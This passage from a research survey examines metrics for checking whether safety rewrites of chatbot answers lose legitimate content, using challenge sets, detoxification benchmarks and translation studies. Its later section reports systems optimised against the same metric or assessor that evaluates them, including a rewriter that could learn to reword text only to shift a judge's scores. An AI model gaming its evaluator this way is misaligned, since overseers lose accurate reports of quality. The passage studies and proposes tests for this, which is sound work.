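Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) offer another explanation in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*. Successful rewrites from ordinary systems tend to stay close to the original, and failed ones tend to differ more from it, so similarity can predict quality without separating wanted changes from unwanted ones. To test this, they built 500 rewrites in pairs, where one rewrite keeps the content but changes much of the wording, and the other stays close to the wording but contains an error. For example, the faulty rewrite of a headline about the president of China having lunch with the Brazilian president says he had lunch with the Brazilian first lady.

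These are the correlations with human ratings of content, with every metric comparing the rewrite to its source:

| Metric | Existing system outputs | New test set | Its 50 detoxification items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 | −0.13 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| Llama 3 70B as judge | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The judge looks no better than BERTScore on existing data but far better on the new set. The similarity metrics do much worse on the new set partly because Pauli and colleagues deliberately paired close wording with errors. Results for real rewriters would presumably fall between the two columns. But similarity metrics miss small changes like replacing "30 days" with "a reasonable time", so the new set is closer to the tenant's problem.

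Pauli and colleagues also propose a metric that takes the wanted change into account. A language model estimates how likely each word of the rewrite is under three instructions: rewrite the source in the new style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. The score is

*C* = (1/*n*) Σ log max(*pᵢ*(style), *pᵢ*(paraphrase), *pᵢ*(repeat))

where *n* is the number of words or word parts in the rewrite. A word that is unlikely under all three instructions probably brings in content that does not belong there. This metric correlated at 0.57 with people on the new test set, using a model with 8 billion parameters. For safety rewriting it has an obvious gap, because the sum runs over the words in the rewrite and has no term for words that are missing. A skipped passage lowers the score only if it makes the next word less likely.

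In the two data sets where Pauli and colleagues could compare the two approaches, every metric agreed better with people when it used the source instead of a reference. This is encouraging for live safety layers, which have no references. Protasov and colleagues nevertheless recommend xCOMET for content, mainly because it considers input, rewrite and reference together. In their own results, however, plain input similarity correlated better with human judgments in five languages.

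### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

Suppose one rewriter drops one of ten equally important statements from every answer, and annotators still judge that each rewrite means the same as its draft. Another rewriter completely ruins one answer in ten and leaves the rest intact. Both have an average collateral loss of 10 percent, but the first gets a content score of 100 percent and the second gets 90. A yes-or-no question measures how often people accept a rewrite, but not how much meaning is lost or whether a "no" stands for an omission, a distortion or an addition.

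The French data from 2025 suggest how much detail a finer scale can add. The organisers had a language model grade 600 human rewrites on a five-step scale. The model rated 10.8 percent as having the same content, 61.6 percent as slightly changed in tone, 24.3 percent as less emotionally intense, and only 3.3 percent as having lost some or all of their content. With a yes-or-no question, the roughly 86 percent with changes in tone or intensity would have to be counted as either preserving the content or not.

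### The joint score

The competitions rank systems by a joint score, *J*, which multiplies the three qualities for each text and averages the products:

*J* = (1/*n*) Σ *STAᵢ* · *SIMᵢ* · *FLᵢ*

*STA* is style transfer accuracy (how non-toxic the rewrite is), *SIM* is similarity in content and *FL* is fluency, each between 0 and 1. Multiplying has one clear advantage over averaging. A polite, fluent sentence on an entirely different topic, with scores of 1, 0 and 1, averages 0.67 but gets a *J* of 0. Partial failures are harder to tell apart:

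| Invented rewrite | Style | Similarity | Fluency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite and faithful, but garbled | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| Faithful and fluent, but still toxic | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.405 |
| Polite and fluent, but with much of the meaning gone | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.405 |
| Mediocre in every way | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.405 |

A moderator might publish the garbled text but would have to block the toxic one. The product of the scores doesn't show this difference, just as it didn't for the rewrites of the tenant's answer.

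In 2024, the automatic *J* used a toxicity classifier, input similarity and chrF, and its scores sometimes differed greatly from human judgments. For English, a baseline that only deletes listed swear words scored 0.447 on the automatic *J*, higher than the 0.408 of a team that prompted the Kimi chatbot. On the human *J*, computed from the workers' answers, deletion scored 0.470 and the chatbot scored 0.907, the best result in that language. For Chinese, the human reference rewrites scored 0.925 on the human *J* and 0.201 on the automatic *J*.

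*AMEND* (Wang, 2026) avoids part of the problem by setting minimum scores before ranking. The system generates up to three rewrites of each sentence and discards any that score below 0.72 for meaning or 0.70 for fluency. It ranks the rest by a weighted sum in which low toxicity counts for 55 percent. It sets no minimum for safety, but tries once more if toxic words remain. In the final test, about 12 percent of outputs still contained a word from the list of toxic terms. Wang still reports the overall result as a product of three scores, which can hide the trade-offs the minimum scores were meant to prevent.

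### A revised formula that rewards doing nothing

For 2025, the PAN organisers replaced all three parts of *J*:

- The toxicity score now depends on the input and the reference as well. A rewrite gets 0 if the classifier rates it more toxic than the input and 1 if it rates it less toxic than the reference.
- Content similarity is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.4 for similarity to the input and 0.6 for similarity to the reference.
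- xCOMET replaces chrF as the measure of fluency.

Protasov and colleagues found that the old formula agreed least with the human *J* in all nine languages. The new formula agreed most in five. In the other four, a simpler product of xCOMET and the toxicity score agreed slightly more, so a separate similarity term did not always help.

But the new formula gives much higher scores to a program that copies the toxic sentence unchanged. Copying averaged 0.126 over the nine languages in 2024, when the best system scored 0.523. In 2025 it averaged 0.475, and the best system scored 0.685. In Amharic, copying scored 0.461, higher than GPT-4 (0.412) and Dang and D'Elia's system (0.446), which had the highest average overall. The rule that sets scores to 0 doesn't apply to a copy, because a copy is no more toxic than the input. The classifier also rated many toxic Amharic sentences as fairly harmless.

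The human scoring has a similar weakness. Workers who correctly judged an unchanged copy of a toxic sentence would say that the two texts are equally offensive, mean the same and are equally fluent. The copy would then score 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, more than the 0.411 that people gave the organisers' back-translation baseline, which translates a sentence into English, detoxifies it and translates it back. Some of the new formula's better agreement with people may come from sharing this leniency. A safety team can test for it by scoring unchanged unsafe drafts, which should get no credit, along with its rewrites.

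### Sentences that cannot be made polite

Some sentences are almost entirely abuse, so a polite version would have to say something else. To save annotators' time, the team that built the French data for 2025 used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to identify which sentences could be detoxified. In their larger source, it rejected about 50 percent of the highly toxic sentences and 22 percent of the moderately toxic ones. These shares depend on one model's classifications, but people working in other languages also excluded many sentences. A Japanese annotator rewrote 600 of 3,488 sentences and left out the rest, mostly because they were toxic from beginning to end. For the Hindi data of 2024, a researcher judged 1,007 of 2,328 posts to be detoxifiable.

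The test sets therefore contain only sentences that someone was able to rewrite. A system's score on them does not measure how it handles sentences that nobody could rewrite, where a rewriter is most likely to invent a harmless message that the writer never intended. A company that tests its safety layer only on drafts with a good reference rewrite would also miss these cases. It would do better to report what share of flagged drafts cannot be rewritten faithfully, and to measure collateral loss on the others.

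*DetoxLLM* (2024) describes a system that handles such sentences with a detector, which checks whether the toxic text and its non-toxic version mean the same thing. If they don't, the system treats the text as non-detoxifiable and adds a warning. A chatbot could similarly tell the tenant that it has left out part of the answer.

The line between abuse and content can also be unclear. Dang and D'Elia found that the Hebrew data, which is full of political argument, mixes explicit insults with plain political disapproval. They report that models often either removed legitimate criticism along with the insults, which is collateral loss, or left implicit hostility in place.

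### From a short post to a long answer

Detoxification poses the same basic problem for a metric as rewriting a chatbot's answer, but the texts are very different. In most of these posts, the offence lies in a few words that a rewriter can replace. The landlord's home address, by contrast, contains nothing impolite for a toxicity classifier to flag. The posts are also often badly written, so a rewriter can easily match their fluency, whereas a chatbot's draft usually reads well.

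Length probably matters even more. A post of a dozen words makes about one statement, and a worker can compare two versions at a glance, but a long answer may contain twenty statements. If each has a 95 percent chance of surviving the rewrite, independently of the others, about 36 percent of rewritten answers will keep all twenty. A single embedding for the whole answer may also barely change when the rewrite drops one deadline.

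The detoxification results may therefore apply best to single statements. A team could split a draft into statements, as the formula for collateral loss requires, and ask annotators or an LLM judge whether the rewrite still conveys each permitted one. These are also yes-or-no answers, but the team can add them up to measure how much was lost. The 16,600 ratings do not show how well a judge would do this, because the workers compared pairs of short sentences and never had to find a statement in a page of text.

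## Tests with planted errors

A metric can agree well with human ratings and still miss the errors that matter most. If one rewrite in 200 reverses a piece of advice, a metric that misses every reversal may still score the other 199 accurately, and its correlation with human ratings will barely drop. To find such gaps, researchers plant known errors in texts and check whether the metric's score falls. They call a collection of these test items a *challenge set*.

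A typical item contains a source text, a reference translation and two translations to score, a good one and one with an error. The metric passes the item if it scores the good one higher. Because researchers insert the errors themselves, they don't need anyone to rate the translations, and they can test a rare error as often as they like.

### ACES

Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, built 36,476 such items in 146 language pairs. The items cover 68 kinds of problem, from a changed digit to mistakes that only general knowledge reveals. For each kind, the researchers computed

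*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

where *C* is the number of items on which the metric scores the good version higher and *D* is the number of all other items, including ties. A metric that is always right gets 1, one that is right half the time gets 0, and one that always prefers the error gets −1. These are some of the results:

| Metric | Omitted phrase | Word too general | Wrong number, date, unit or name, or a nonsense word |
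|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.435 | −0.856 | −0.420 |
| chrF | 0.784 | −0.592 | −0.137 |
| BERTScore | 0.750 | −0.190 | −0.058 |
| COMET-22 | 0.806 | 0.538 | 0.461 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.830 | 0.574 | 0.493 |
| Average of 24 metrics | 0.713 | 0.167 | 0.242 |

Omissions were among the easier errors for metrics to detect. The average of 0.713 means metrics scored the complete translation higher about 86 percent of the time. These items were single sentences, though, so a missing phrase was a large part of the text.

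The middle column is closest to the tenant's blurred deadline, since it tests replacements such as "vehicle" for "car". BLEU scored the good version higher than the faulty one only about 7 percent of the time. The faulty version was a copy of the reference with one noun changed, while the good version was a paraphrase, so counting shared words favoured the error. This is a harsh test, but a safety rewriter produces this kind of text when it copies most of a draft and blurs one detail. Some of the planted errors are doubtful, because a program chose the replacements from a dictionary. For example, the test counts changing "son" to "male offspring" as an error.

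Amrhein and colleagues also tested whether metrics use the source when the reference is ambiguous. In one item, the German source shows that a baker is a woman, but the English reference has only "the baker". A metric passes if it scores "the female baker" above "the male baker". On 4,766 such items, CometKiwi-22, which uses no reference, averaged 0.673, while the best reference-based metric, COMET-22, averaged 0.333. A vague ideal answer could cause the same problem in safety rewriting. If the ideal answer omits a deadline that was in the draft, a metric can detect that the rewrite lost it only by comparing the rewrite with the draft.

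### DEMETR and the size of the fall

In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) planted 35 kinds of change in English translations from ten languages, producing about 31,000 items. The changes include reversed negations, wrong numbers and several kinds of omission. The sentences were 15 to 25 words long, and people checked that each damaged version differed in only one respect. Most of the 14 metrics tested compare the translation with an English reference, so the results are also relevant to comparing two texts in the same language.

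BLEU scored the undamaged version higher 78.7 percent of the time, a 2021 version of COMET 94.8 percent and BERTScore 98.1 percent. COMET-QE, which uses the source but no reference, did so 85.2 percent of the time, and it was no better than chance at distinguishing a correct translation from an unrelated one.

These percentages don't show how far the score falls. Karpinska and colleagues therefore compared each fall with the one caused by deleting the whole translation:

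*z* = (*S*(good) − *S*(damaged)) / (*S*(good) − *S*(empty))

*S* is the metric's score. BERTScore's *z* was 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.33 for putting the sentence in lower case, a penalty more than seven times as large. COMET-QE's *z* was 0.16 for a reversed negation and 0.41 for two swapped neighbouring words.

BERTScore might therefore give "30 days" a higher score than "60 days" whenever it scores both versions. But a live safety layer has only one rewrite to check, and a 4 percent drop in score could easily be mistaken for the effect of harmless rewording.

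### The 2025 challenge sets

The WMT (2025) challenge-set task has three rounds. Teams called breakers write difficult items, metric developers score them, and the breakers analyse the scores. Because WMT asks for items that current metrics handle badly, metrics probably fail more often on them than on ordinary texts.

One of the 2025 sets, CoDrift, has 3,326 items in three language pairs. Its translations begin faithfully and then drift into fluent text unrelated to the source. A language model wrote the continuations, and the researchers varied their length and how close they stayed to the topic. According to Lavie and colleagues, CometKiwi and MetricX often gave such translations high scores. They could also give high scores to a rewrite that keeps the tenant's first two sentences and then fills the answer with general remarks about renting.

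*GAMBIT+* (2025), by Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, tests whether metrics score masculine and feminine translations differently. The source texts mention an occupation without revealing the person's gender, and each is paired with one translation of each kind. An unbiased metric should give both nearly the same score. The set covers 33 language pairs, with more than 8,500 source texts in each. All ten metrics analysed showed a statistically significant difference. Lavie and colleagues report that the average gap, after normalisation, was over 100 percent for the metric UvA-MT, about 70 percent for rankedCOMET and less than 4 percent for the Polycand metrics. Most metrics scored masculine translations higher overall, but often scored feminine ones higher for jobs such as nursing and cleaning.

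*MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) tested how metrics score very bad translations, using six Japanese-to-Chinese systems saved at different points in training. The earliest system produced almost pure nonsense, but the metric UvA-MT scored it about as highly as the good systems in WMT's competition. This may be because UvA-MT relies on the probability a language model assigns to the words of a translation, and repetitive nonsense can be easy to predict.

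Knowles and colleagues also gave the metrics empty translations of 40 Japanese texts, which ranged from single punctuation marks to whole passages. Although an empty translation omits everything, mr7.2.1, a metric based on a prompted language model, scored some of the empty versions of the longest texts in the top half of its range. MetricX-25 generally put empty translations in the middle of its range. Ten texts of each length are too few to establish how common the problem is, but any developer can easily repeat the test.

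The remaining 2025 set, SSA-MTE, contains human ratings of translations involving African languages but no planted errors. WMT continued the challenge-set task in 2026 and also invited items that test whether a program can recognise error-free texts.

### Names, long texts and harmless changes

Two studies from 2026 suggest that trained metrics still miss some errors. *REBEAL* (2026) plants errors in the reference and checks whether metrics respond. No metric detected a swapped name, although the swap changed which translation system a metric ranked first. chrF and BERTScore could miss even substantial damage in a long segment because the surrounding text masked it.

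If the exception for itemised deductions takes up 12 words of the tenant's answer, removing it deletes 20 percent of a 60-word answer but only 2 percent of a 600-word one, even though the tenant loses the same information in both cases.

*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) tests metrics on both planted errors and acceptable variations, such as another way of writing a name or dividing sentences. Every metric scored the original translation higher than an unrelated one or a version with its words shuffled. But metrics often missed a wrong tense, a wrong title or an ancient word translated in its modern sense. Nearly all the metrics tolerated the acceptable variations.

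Such variations serve as controls. Without them, a metric that lowers its score for every change would look perfect. Knowles and colleagues ran a control test with 20 pairs of English sentences that differed only in British or American spelling. The metric mr7.2.1 gave both versions the same score in 11 pairs. Polycand-2 gave them different scores in every pair and scored the American version higher in 16.

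### Entailment models and LLM judges

Neither ACES nor DEMETR tested a prompted LLM judge or an entailment model. An *entailment model* estimates whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Such a model seems well suited to finding dropped conditions, but it matters which text is checked for following from the other.

If the rewrite leaves out the warning to keep proof of posting and changes nothing else, everything in it still follows from the draft. An entailment model that checks only this direction will find no fault. The evaluator also has to check whether each permitted statement in the draft follows from the rewrite. This second check detects the missing warning, while the first is useful for finding additions.

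An LLM judge can answer both questions and explain its answers. The judge that Pauli and colleagues tested did well on misleadingly similar rewrites, which gives some reason for confidence within one language. But their result combines different errors, so it doesn't show whether the judge would notice a dropped exception as reliably as a changed name. Another reason to test omissions separately is that mr7.2.1 gave high scores to empty translations.

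### A proposed challenge set for safety rewrites

Nobody has yet tested the following proposed design. It starts from a clean rewrite of the tenant's answer, which removes only the insult and the landlord's home address. Suppose the draft also includes the warning "Do not accept a partial payment marked as final, or you may lose the rest." Each damaged version changes one thing in the clean rewrite.

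| Planted error | What should catch it | What may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| "Within 30 days" becomes "within a reasonable time" | An entailment model that checks whether the draft's deadline follows from the rewrite | The same model in the other direction, since 30 days may count as a reasonable time |
| The exception for itemised deductions disappears | An LLM judge with a list of the draft's permitted statements | An embedding of the whole answer, which may hardly change |
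| "Must return the deposit" becomes "need not return the deposit" | An entailment model, because the two statements contradict each other | Word overlap and embeddings, because most words stay the same |
| "Must return the deposit" becomes "may have to return the deposit" | An LLM judge with instructions to compare how certain the statements are | An entailment model that accepts the weaker claim as following from the stronger one |
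| The warning about partial payments disappears | An entailment model that looks for each draft statement in the rewrite | A metric that mainly rewards fluency, because the remaining text reads well |
| "Consult a professional before taking any action" appears at the end | An entailment model that checks whether each statement in the rewrite follows from the draft | A metric that checks only whether the draft's statements survive |

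The entries about metrics are predictions that the test might refute. The added caution should increase the number of unwanted additions and leave *L* unchanged.

These tests are too easy if the clean rewrite copies the draft's wording, because any damage then makes the text less similar to the draft, and even BLEU may pass. ACES addresses this by testing wrong numbers and names at three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the good version uses very different words from the reference, while the faulty version copies the reference except for the error.

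The tenant's set could do the same with the draft in place of the reference. Suppose the draft is "The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days." A good paraphrase is "Your landlord has 30 days to give the deposit back", which shares five of its ten words with the draft. The faulty version, "The landlord need not return the deposit within 30 days", shares eight of ten. A metric has to be sensitive to meaning to score the paraphrase higher.

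The most important control compares the unedited draft with the clean rewrite. The rewrite removes only the insult and the home address, so a score for preserving permitted content should not fall. A metric that measures similarity to the whole draft will fail this control. An LLM judge may fail it too unless it receives the policy or a list of intended removals. Another control could change "30 days" to "thirty days".

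For each planted error, the team would report how often the metric scores the good version higher, counting ties as failures. For each control, it would report how often the score falls by more than a margin chosen in advance. The team could also adapt the *z* measure, using a refusal in place of the empty translation. If the clean rewrite scores 90, the version with the vague deadline 86 and a refusal 10, then *z* is 4/80, or 0.05. If writing "thirty days" lowers the score to 84, its *z* is 0.075. This metric penalises the vague deadline, but less than it penalises a harmless spelling change.

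One tenant's answer is only a template, so the team would need many drafts on different subjects, preferably including some long ones. Even if a metric caught the reversed negation in all of 100 independent test drafts, it could still miss up to about 3 percent of similar cases, at 95 percent confidence.

### How often rewriters make these errors

Planted errors show whether a metric can detect a kind of damage, but they cannot show how often real rewriters cause it. The difference matters because a metric's overall detection rate depends on the mix of errors:

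*overall rate* = Σ *fₑ cₑ*

Here *fₑ* is the share of real errors that are of type *e*, and *cₑ* is the share of those that the metric catches. Suppose a metric catches 95 percent of reversed negations and 40 percent of vague deadlines. On a challenge set with equal numbers of each, it catches 67.5 percent of errors overall. If a real rewriter makes 19 deadlines vague for every negation it reverses, the metric catches about 43 percent of its errors.

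People therefore have to annotate a sample of real rewrites to estimate the shares. Detection rates may also differ on real rewrites, since a real rewriter can shorten, reorder and soften an answer at once, whereas each planted error changes one thing. An annotated sample would also reveal kinds of damage that nobody thought to plant.

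## What happens when a system is trained to please the metric

A metric's blind spots matter more once developers use the metric to build the system, because a program that always picks the highest-scoring text will tend to pick texts whose faults the metric doesn't detect. Translation researchers have studied this problem for several years. It also affects safety rewriting, because some developers train a rewriter with the same program that later approves its output.

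### Two ways to choose a translation by metric

A translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation. The standard method searches for the most probable one, but for some models that is often no text at all. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022) compares methods in which the model generates many candidates and a metric then selects one.

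*Reranking* uses quality estimation, which needs no reference translation:

*ŷ* = arg max *f*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is the source text, *y* is a candidate and *f* is the metric's score. "Arg max" means the candidate with the highest score. Developers can also make *f* a weighted sum of several metrics.

*Minimum Bayes risk decoding* (MBR) uses a metric that compares a translation with a reference. No reference exists while the system is translating, so the candidates serve as references for one another:

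*ŷ* = arg max (1/*M*) Σ *u*(*yⱼ*, *y*)

The sum runs over *M* candidates, and *u*(*yⱼ*, *y*) is the metric's score for *y* with *yⱼ* as the reference. MBR picks the candidate that is most similar, on average, to the others. For 20 candidates, reranking requires 20 scores and MBR requires about 400 comparisons.

MBR works well only if the model's candidates are good on the whole. Suppose a safety rewriter produces 20 versions of the tenant's answer, of which 12 say "a reasonable time" and 8 keep "30 days". If *u* is 1 when two versions agree on the deadline and 0 when they don't, a vague version averages 0.6 and a precise one 0.4, so MBR would choose a vague one.

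### Why the winner's score is too high

A metric's score reflects a text's true quality plus some error. The candidate with the highest score is therefore likely to be better than average, but its score is also likely to overstate its quality.

In an invented example, a system picks whichever of 20 candidates scores highest on a metric. True quality and the metric's error are independent and follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 points. On average, the winner scores about 9 points higher than a typical candidate, but only about 3 of those points are real improvement. A second metric that shares half of the first one's error would show a gain of about 6 points, while one with unrelated errors would show the true gain of about 3.

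The reader gets a better text in this example, but the metric used to choose it overstates the improvement threefold, and a related metric overstates it twofold.

### The automatic ranking of 2025

In 2025, WMT published an automatic ranking of the competing translation systems before the human scores were ready (*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that the ranking might favour systems that use reranking or minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. To reduce this bias, they combined three trained metrics and two LLM judges for most language pairs. They acknowledged that scores from different trained metrics often correlate, and that some teams had used the LLM judges' scoring method to train their systems.

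Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first in this ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later judged. The human results, in Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, were less favourable. These are five of the 15 pairs:

| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT's human rank | Its human score | Human score of the best system |
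|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English–Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English–Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The ranks include the human translations, and a range means the scores were too close to separate. Gemini 2.5 Pro never came first in the automatic ranking for these five pairs, but it reached the top group in 14 of all 16 pairs.

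The organisers suggest that training may explain the difference. The developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT had used reinforcement learning, with scores from xCOMET and an LLM judge as the reward. The ranking used a smaller version of xCOMET and the same judging method with other language models, so its metrics were closely related to those used in training.

Training is probably not the whole explanation. When translating into Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead. Quality-estimation metrics tend not to penalize this error, whether or not the system was trained on them.

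### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem *metric interference*. It occurs when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. Interference is direct if they use the metric to choose among finished outputs, as in MBR, and indirect if the metric influences training.

To study the direct kind, they had one translation model produce 20 candidates for each text and chose among them by MBR. BLEURT, one of the metrics they used, is another metric trained on human ratings. These are some of the results for English to Chinese:

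| How the system chose its output | COMET-22 | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most probable word at each step | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 |

COMET-22 and BLEURT each scored their own selection highest. In this language direction, each scored the other's selection slightly below the ordinary output, but in the other three, both metrics scored both selections above it. Their scores for single texts correlate at 0.75, probably because the metrics have similar designs and training data.

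chrF fell sharply, but this doesn't prove that the translations got worse. MBR may favour wording that differs from the reference, which chrF penalises even when the meaning is right.

Scores for single passages show the distortion more clearly. Pombal and colleagues found that when MBR with COMET-22 left a passage's chrF score unchanged, its COMET-22 score rose by almost 2 points on average. In ordinary comparisons, a gain of that size would mean that people prefer the new system about 95 percent of the time, but that conversion doesn't hold when COMET-22 was used to choose the text. They found a similar distortion when they compared COMET-22 with human scores from WMT 2024.

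Interference was weaker when metrics influenced training indirectly, by selecting the data. The researchers trained copies of a small language model on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by one of three quality-estimation metrics. Most metrics scored metric-based selection above random selection. But each of the three scored the model trained on its own selection highest, so their scores couldn't show which selection was best.

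### A correction without human ratings

Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction called MintAdjust. It learns to predict COMET-22 scores from other metrics' scores, using translations that were chosen without COMET-22. For a system that did use COMET-22, MintAdjust replaces the inflated score with its prediction. This requires no human ratings, but the other metrics' scores may be inflated too.

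They tested it on a WMT 2024 system called Tower-v2, which had used MBR with COMET-22. That system came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, but not in the human one. The test used SPA to measure agreement with people on pairs that included Tower-v2:

| Metric | All pairs | Pairs with other strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
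| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MintAdjust hardly improved on COMET-22. Switching to MetricX or xCOMET hardly improved on it either, which is more surprising because many researchers recommend evaluating with a different metric. A single related metric may share too many errors to help.

One version of MintAdjust reached 0.866 on all pairs, but it was the best of 18 that the researchers tried on the same data, so the figure is probably too high. It also used only metrics that need references. The versions that used only reference-free metrics scored 0.820, below uncorrected COMET-22. This makes the method unpromising for live safety rewrites, which have no references.

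### People often prefer the results

Choosing by metric can still improve translations. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) found that people rated translations significantly higher when they were chosen by MBR with BLEURT. These translations scored lower on BLEU, so judging them by word overlap would have been misleading. Fernandes and colleagues also found that people usually preferred translations chosen by reranking or MBR to the standard output, although the trained metrics did not always predict which system people would rate best.

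The 2025 results include similar cases. Algharb, a system that used both quality estimation and MBR, came first in the human ranking for English to Chinese translation, ahead of three systems with better automatic scores. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best in ten language pairs among open systems with at most 20 billion parameters. A safety team therefore has no reason to avoid metrics when it builds a rewriter, but it needs another way to find out how much they helped.

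### A safety rewriter trained by its own assessor

PolicyMem, the system that Bei and colleagues built, takes metric-based selection into safety rewriting. Its assessor and its rewriter come from the same family of small open models, Qwen2.5. The developers train them in this order:

1. They train the assessor on answers that carry safety labels, then freeze it.
2. The rewriter generates several revisions of each unsafe answer, given the user's request and the policies at issue.
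3. The assessor scores each revision by how confident it is that the revision is safe. The highest-scoring one becomes a training example if it passes a threshold. If none passes, the developers leave that answer out.
4. After training on these examples, the rewriter generates new revisions. The developers pair ones that the assessor confidently accepts with ones it confidently rejects, and train the rewriter to favour the accepted ones.

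Step 3 uses the reranking formula, with the assessor's confidence as *f*. In use, the same assessor approved 99.1 percent of rewrites on the first attempt.

This figure shows how well the rewriter satisfies the assessor, which receives the request and the rewrite but not the draft, so it cannot detect collateral loss. If two rewrites of the tenant's answer are equally safe, but one has "30 days" and the other has "a reasonable time", the selection rule does not favour the precise one. If the assessor is slightly more confident about vague answers, training could make the rewriter vaguer, though the study did not test this.

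For a separate evaluation, Bei and colleagues used two LLM judges, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2. Both received the request, the violated policies, the draft and the rewrite, and scored three qualities from 1 to 4. A rewrite was good on all counts if it got at least 3 for safety, information and helpfulness. The judges could skip helpfulness if the request had no legitimate part. These are the averages over five test sets, with one rewrite per answer:

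| Rewriter | Safety | Information kept | Helpfulness | Good on all counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 2.59 | 3.65 | 2.26 | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 2.92 | 3.67 | 2.46 | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 3.49 | 3.56 | 2.88 | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, taught by GPT-4o | 3.80 | 3.48 | 2.83 | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, taught by the assessor | 3.98 | 3.50 | 2.84 | 76.8% |

"Untrained" here means without special training for rewriting.

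The gap between 99.1 and 76.8 percent comes mostly from answers that failed on information or helpfulness, which the assessor does not check, rather than from unsafe answers that it approved. A failing safety score is 1 or 2, at least 2 points below the maximum, so with an average of 3.98, at most about 1 percent of ratings can have failed on safety. About 23 percent of ratings failed overall, so at least 22 percent must have failed on information or helpfulness. The averages don't show how these failures divide between the two.

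The separate judges' scores confirm that the training made the rewriter safer. It also scored higher on safety than the same model taught by GPT-4o, and nearly the same on information and helpfulness. In this case, the assessor's incomplete measure of quality was a bigger problem than any exaggeration of safety.

The untrained 3B model's results show why information and helpfulness need separate scores. It kept almost as much information as any rewriter in the table but was the least helpful. A rewriter that changes little can score high on information by keeping the draft's harmless remarks, yet fail to offer the safe advice the user needed. The untrained model's low safety score fits this explanation. Training with the assessor raised helpfulness from 2.26 to 2.84 but lowered information from 3.65 to 3.50.

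Even the 76.8 percent may include rewrites with collateral loss. The instructions let judges give a 3 for information when a rewrite affects "a small amount" of the legitimate content, so the tenant's rewrite could score a 3 and pass despite the missing deadline.

### How to check that a judge is independent

A safety team should measure lost meaning with a metric that it has not used to train the rewriter, select its training examples or filter its output. Otherwise, the score partly measures how well the rewriter has adapted to the metric. In the extreme case, a model may have learned to reword texts solely to shift a judge's scores. The team should also keep one judge out of development entirely, because choosing the best of many versions by a judge's score favors versions that suit that judge.

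A judge can have a different name from the rewriter without being independent of it, so the team should find out which company built each model, which base model it started from, and whether one model wrote or labelled training data for the other. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier findings that LLM judges tend to favour output from their own model family. PolicyMem's two judges come from a different company than its rewriter, which is a good sign. But both judges are OpenAI models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between models from two companies would be. Favouritism towards OpenAI is unlikely to explain PolicyMem's lead, since it should have helped the rival rewriter taught by GPT-4o.

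Companies don't always disclose how they trained a model, so the team should also look for shared mistakes. Suppose people have identified 100 permitted statements that rewrites lost, and each of two judges misses 20 of them. If the judges' mistakes were independent, they would both miss about four of the same statements. If they both miss 15 of the same statements, the second judge adds little. Some overlap is normal because certain losses are hard for any judge to notice, so the team needs to compare this pair's overlap with that of other pairs. Someone should also recheck the shared misses in case the human labels are wrong.

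The most direct test copies the MBR experiments. The team generates 20 rewrites of each draft and keeps two, the one that the training assessor scores highest and one picked at random. The second judge and a group of people then score both without being told which is which. If the judge's scores favor the assessor's choice over the random rewrite by much more than the people's scores do, the judge probably shares the assessor's errors.

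Pombal and colleagues saw a possible sign of this with two LLM judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore. When either judge chose the translations, the other's average score rose slightly, while COMET-22 and chrF scores fell. Without human scores for those translations, we can't tell whether the judges shared an error or detected a real improvement that the other metrics missed. A safety team that runs this test therefore needs human ratings of at least some of the rewrites.

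## Testing what people and programs can still do with the text

A safety team can also evaluate a rewrite by giving it to a person or program that needs it for some task and checking whether the task still succeeds, rather than by measuring its similarity to the draft. The tenant, for example, cannot work out a deadline from "a reasonable time", however well the rewrite scores on a metric.

### Whether metric scores predict failed tasks

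Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues (2022), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*, tested nine metrics on three tasks:

- **Database queries.** A program turns a question about flights into a query that a database can run.
- **Question answering.** A program finds the answer to a question in a paragraph.
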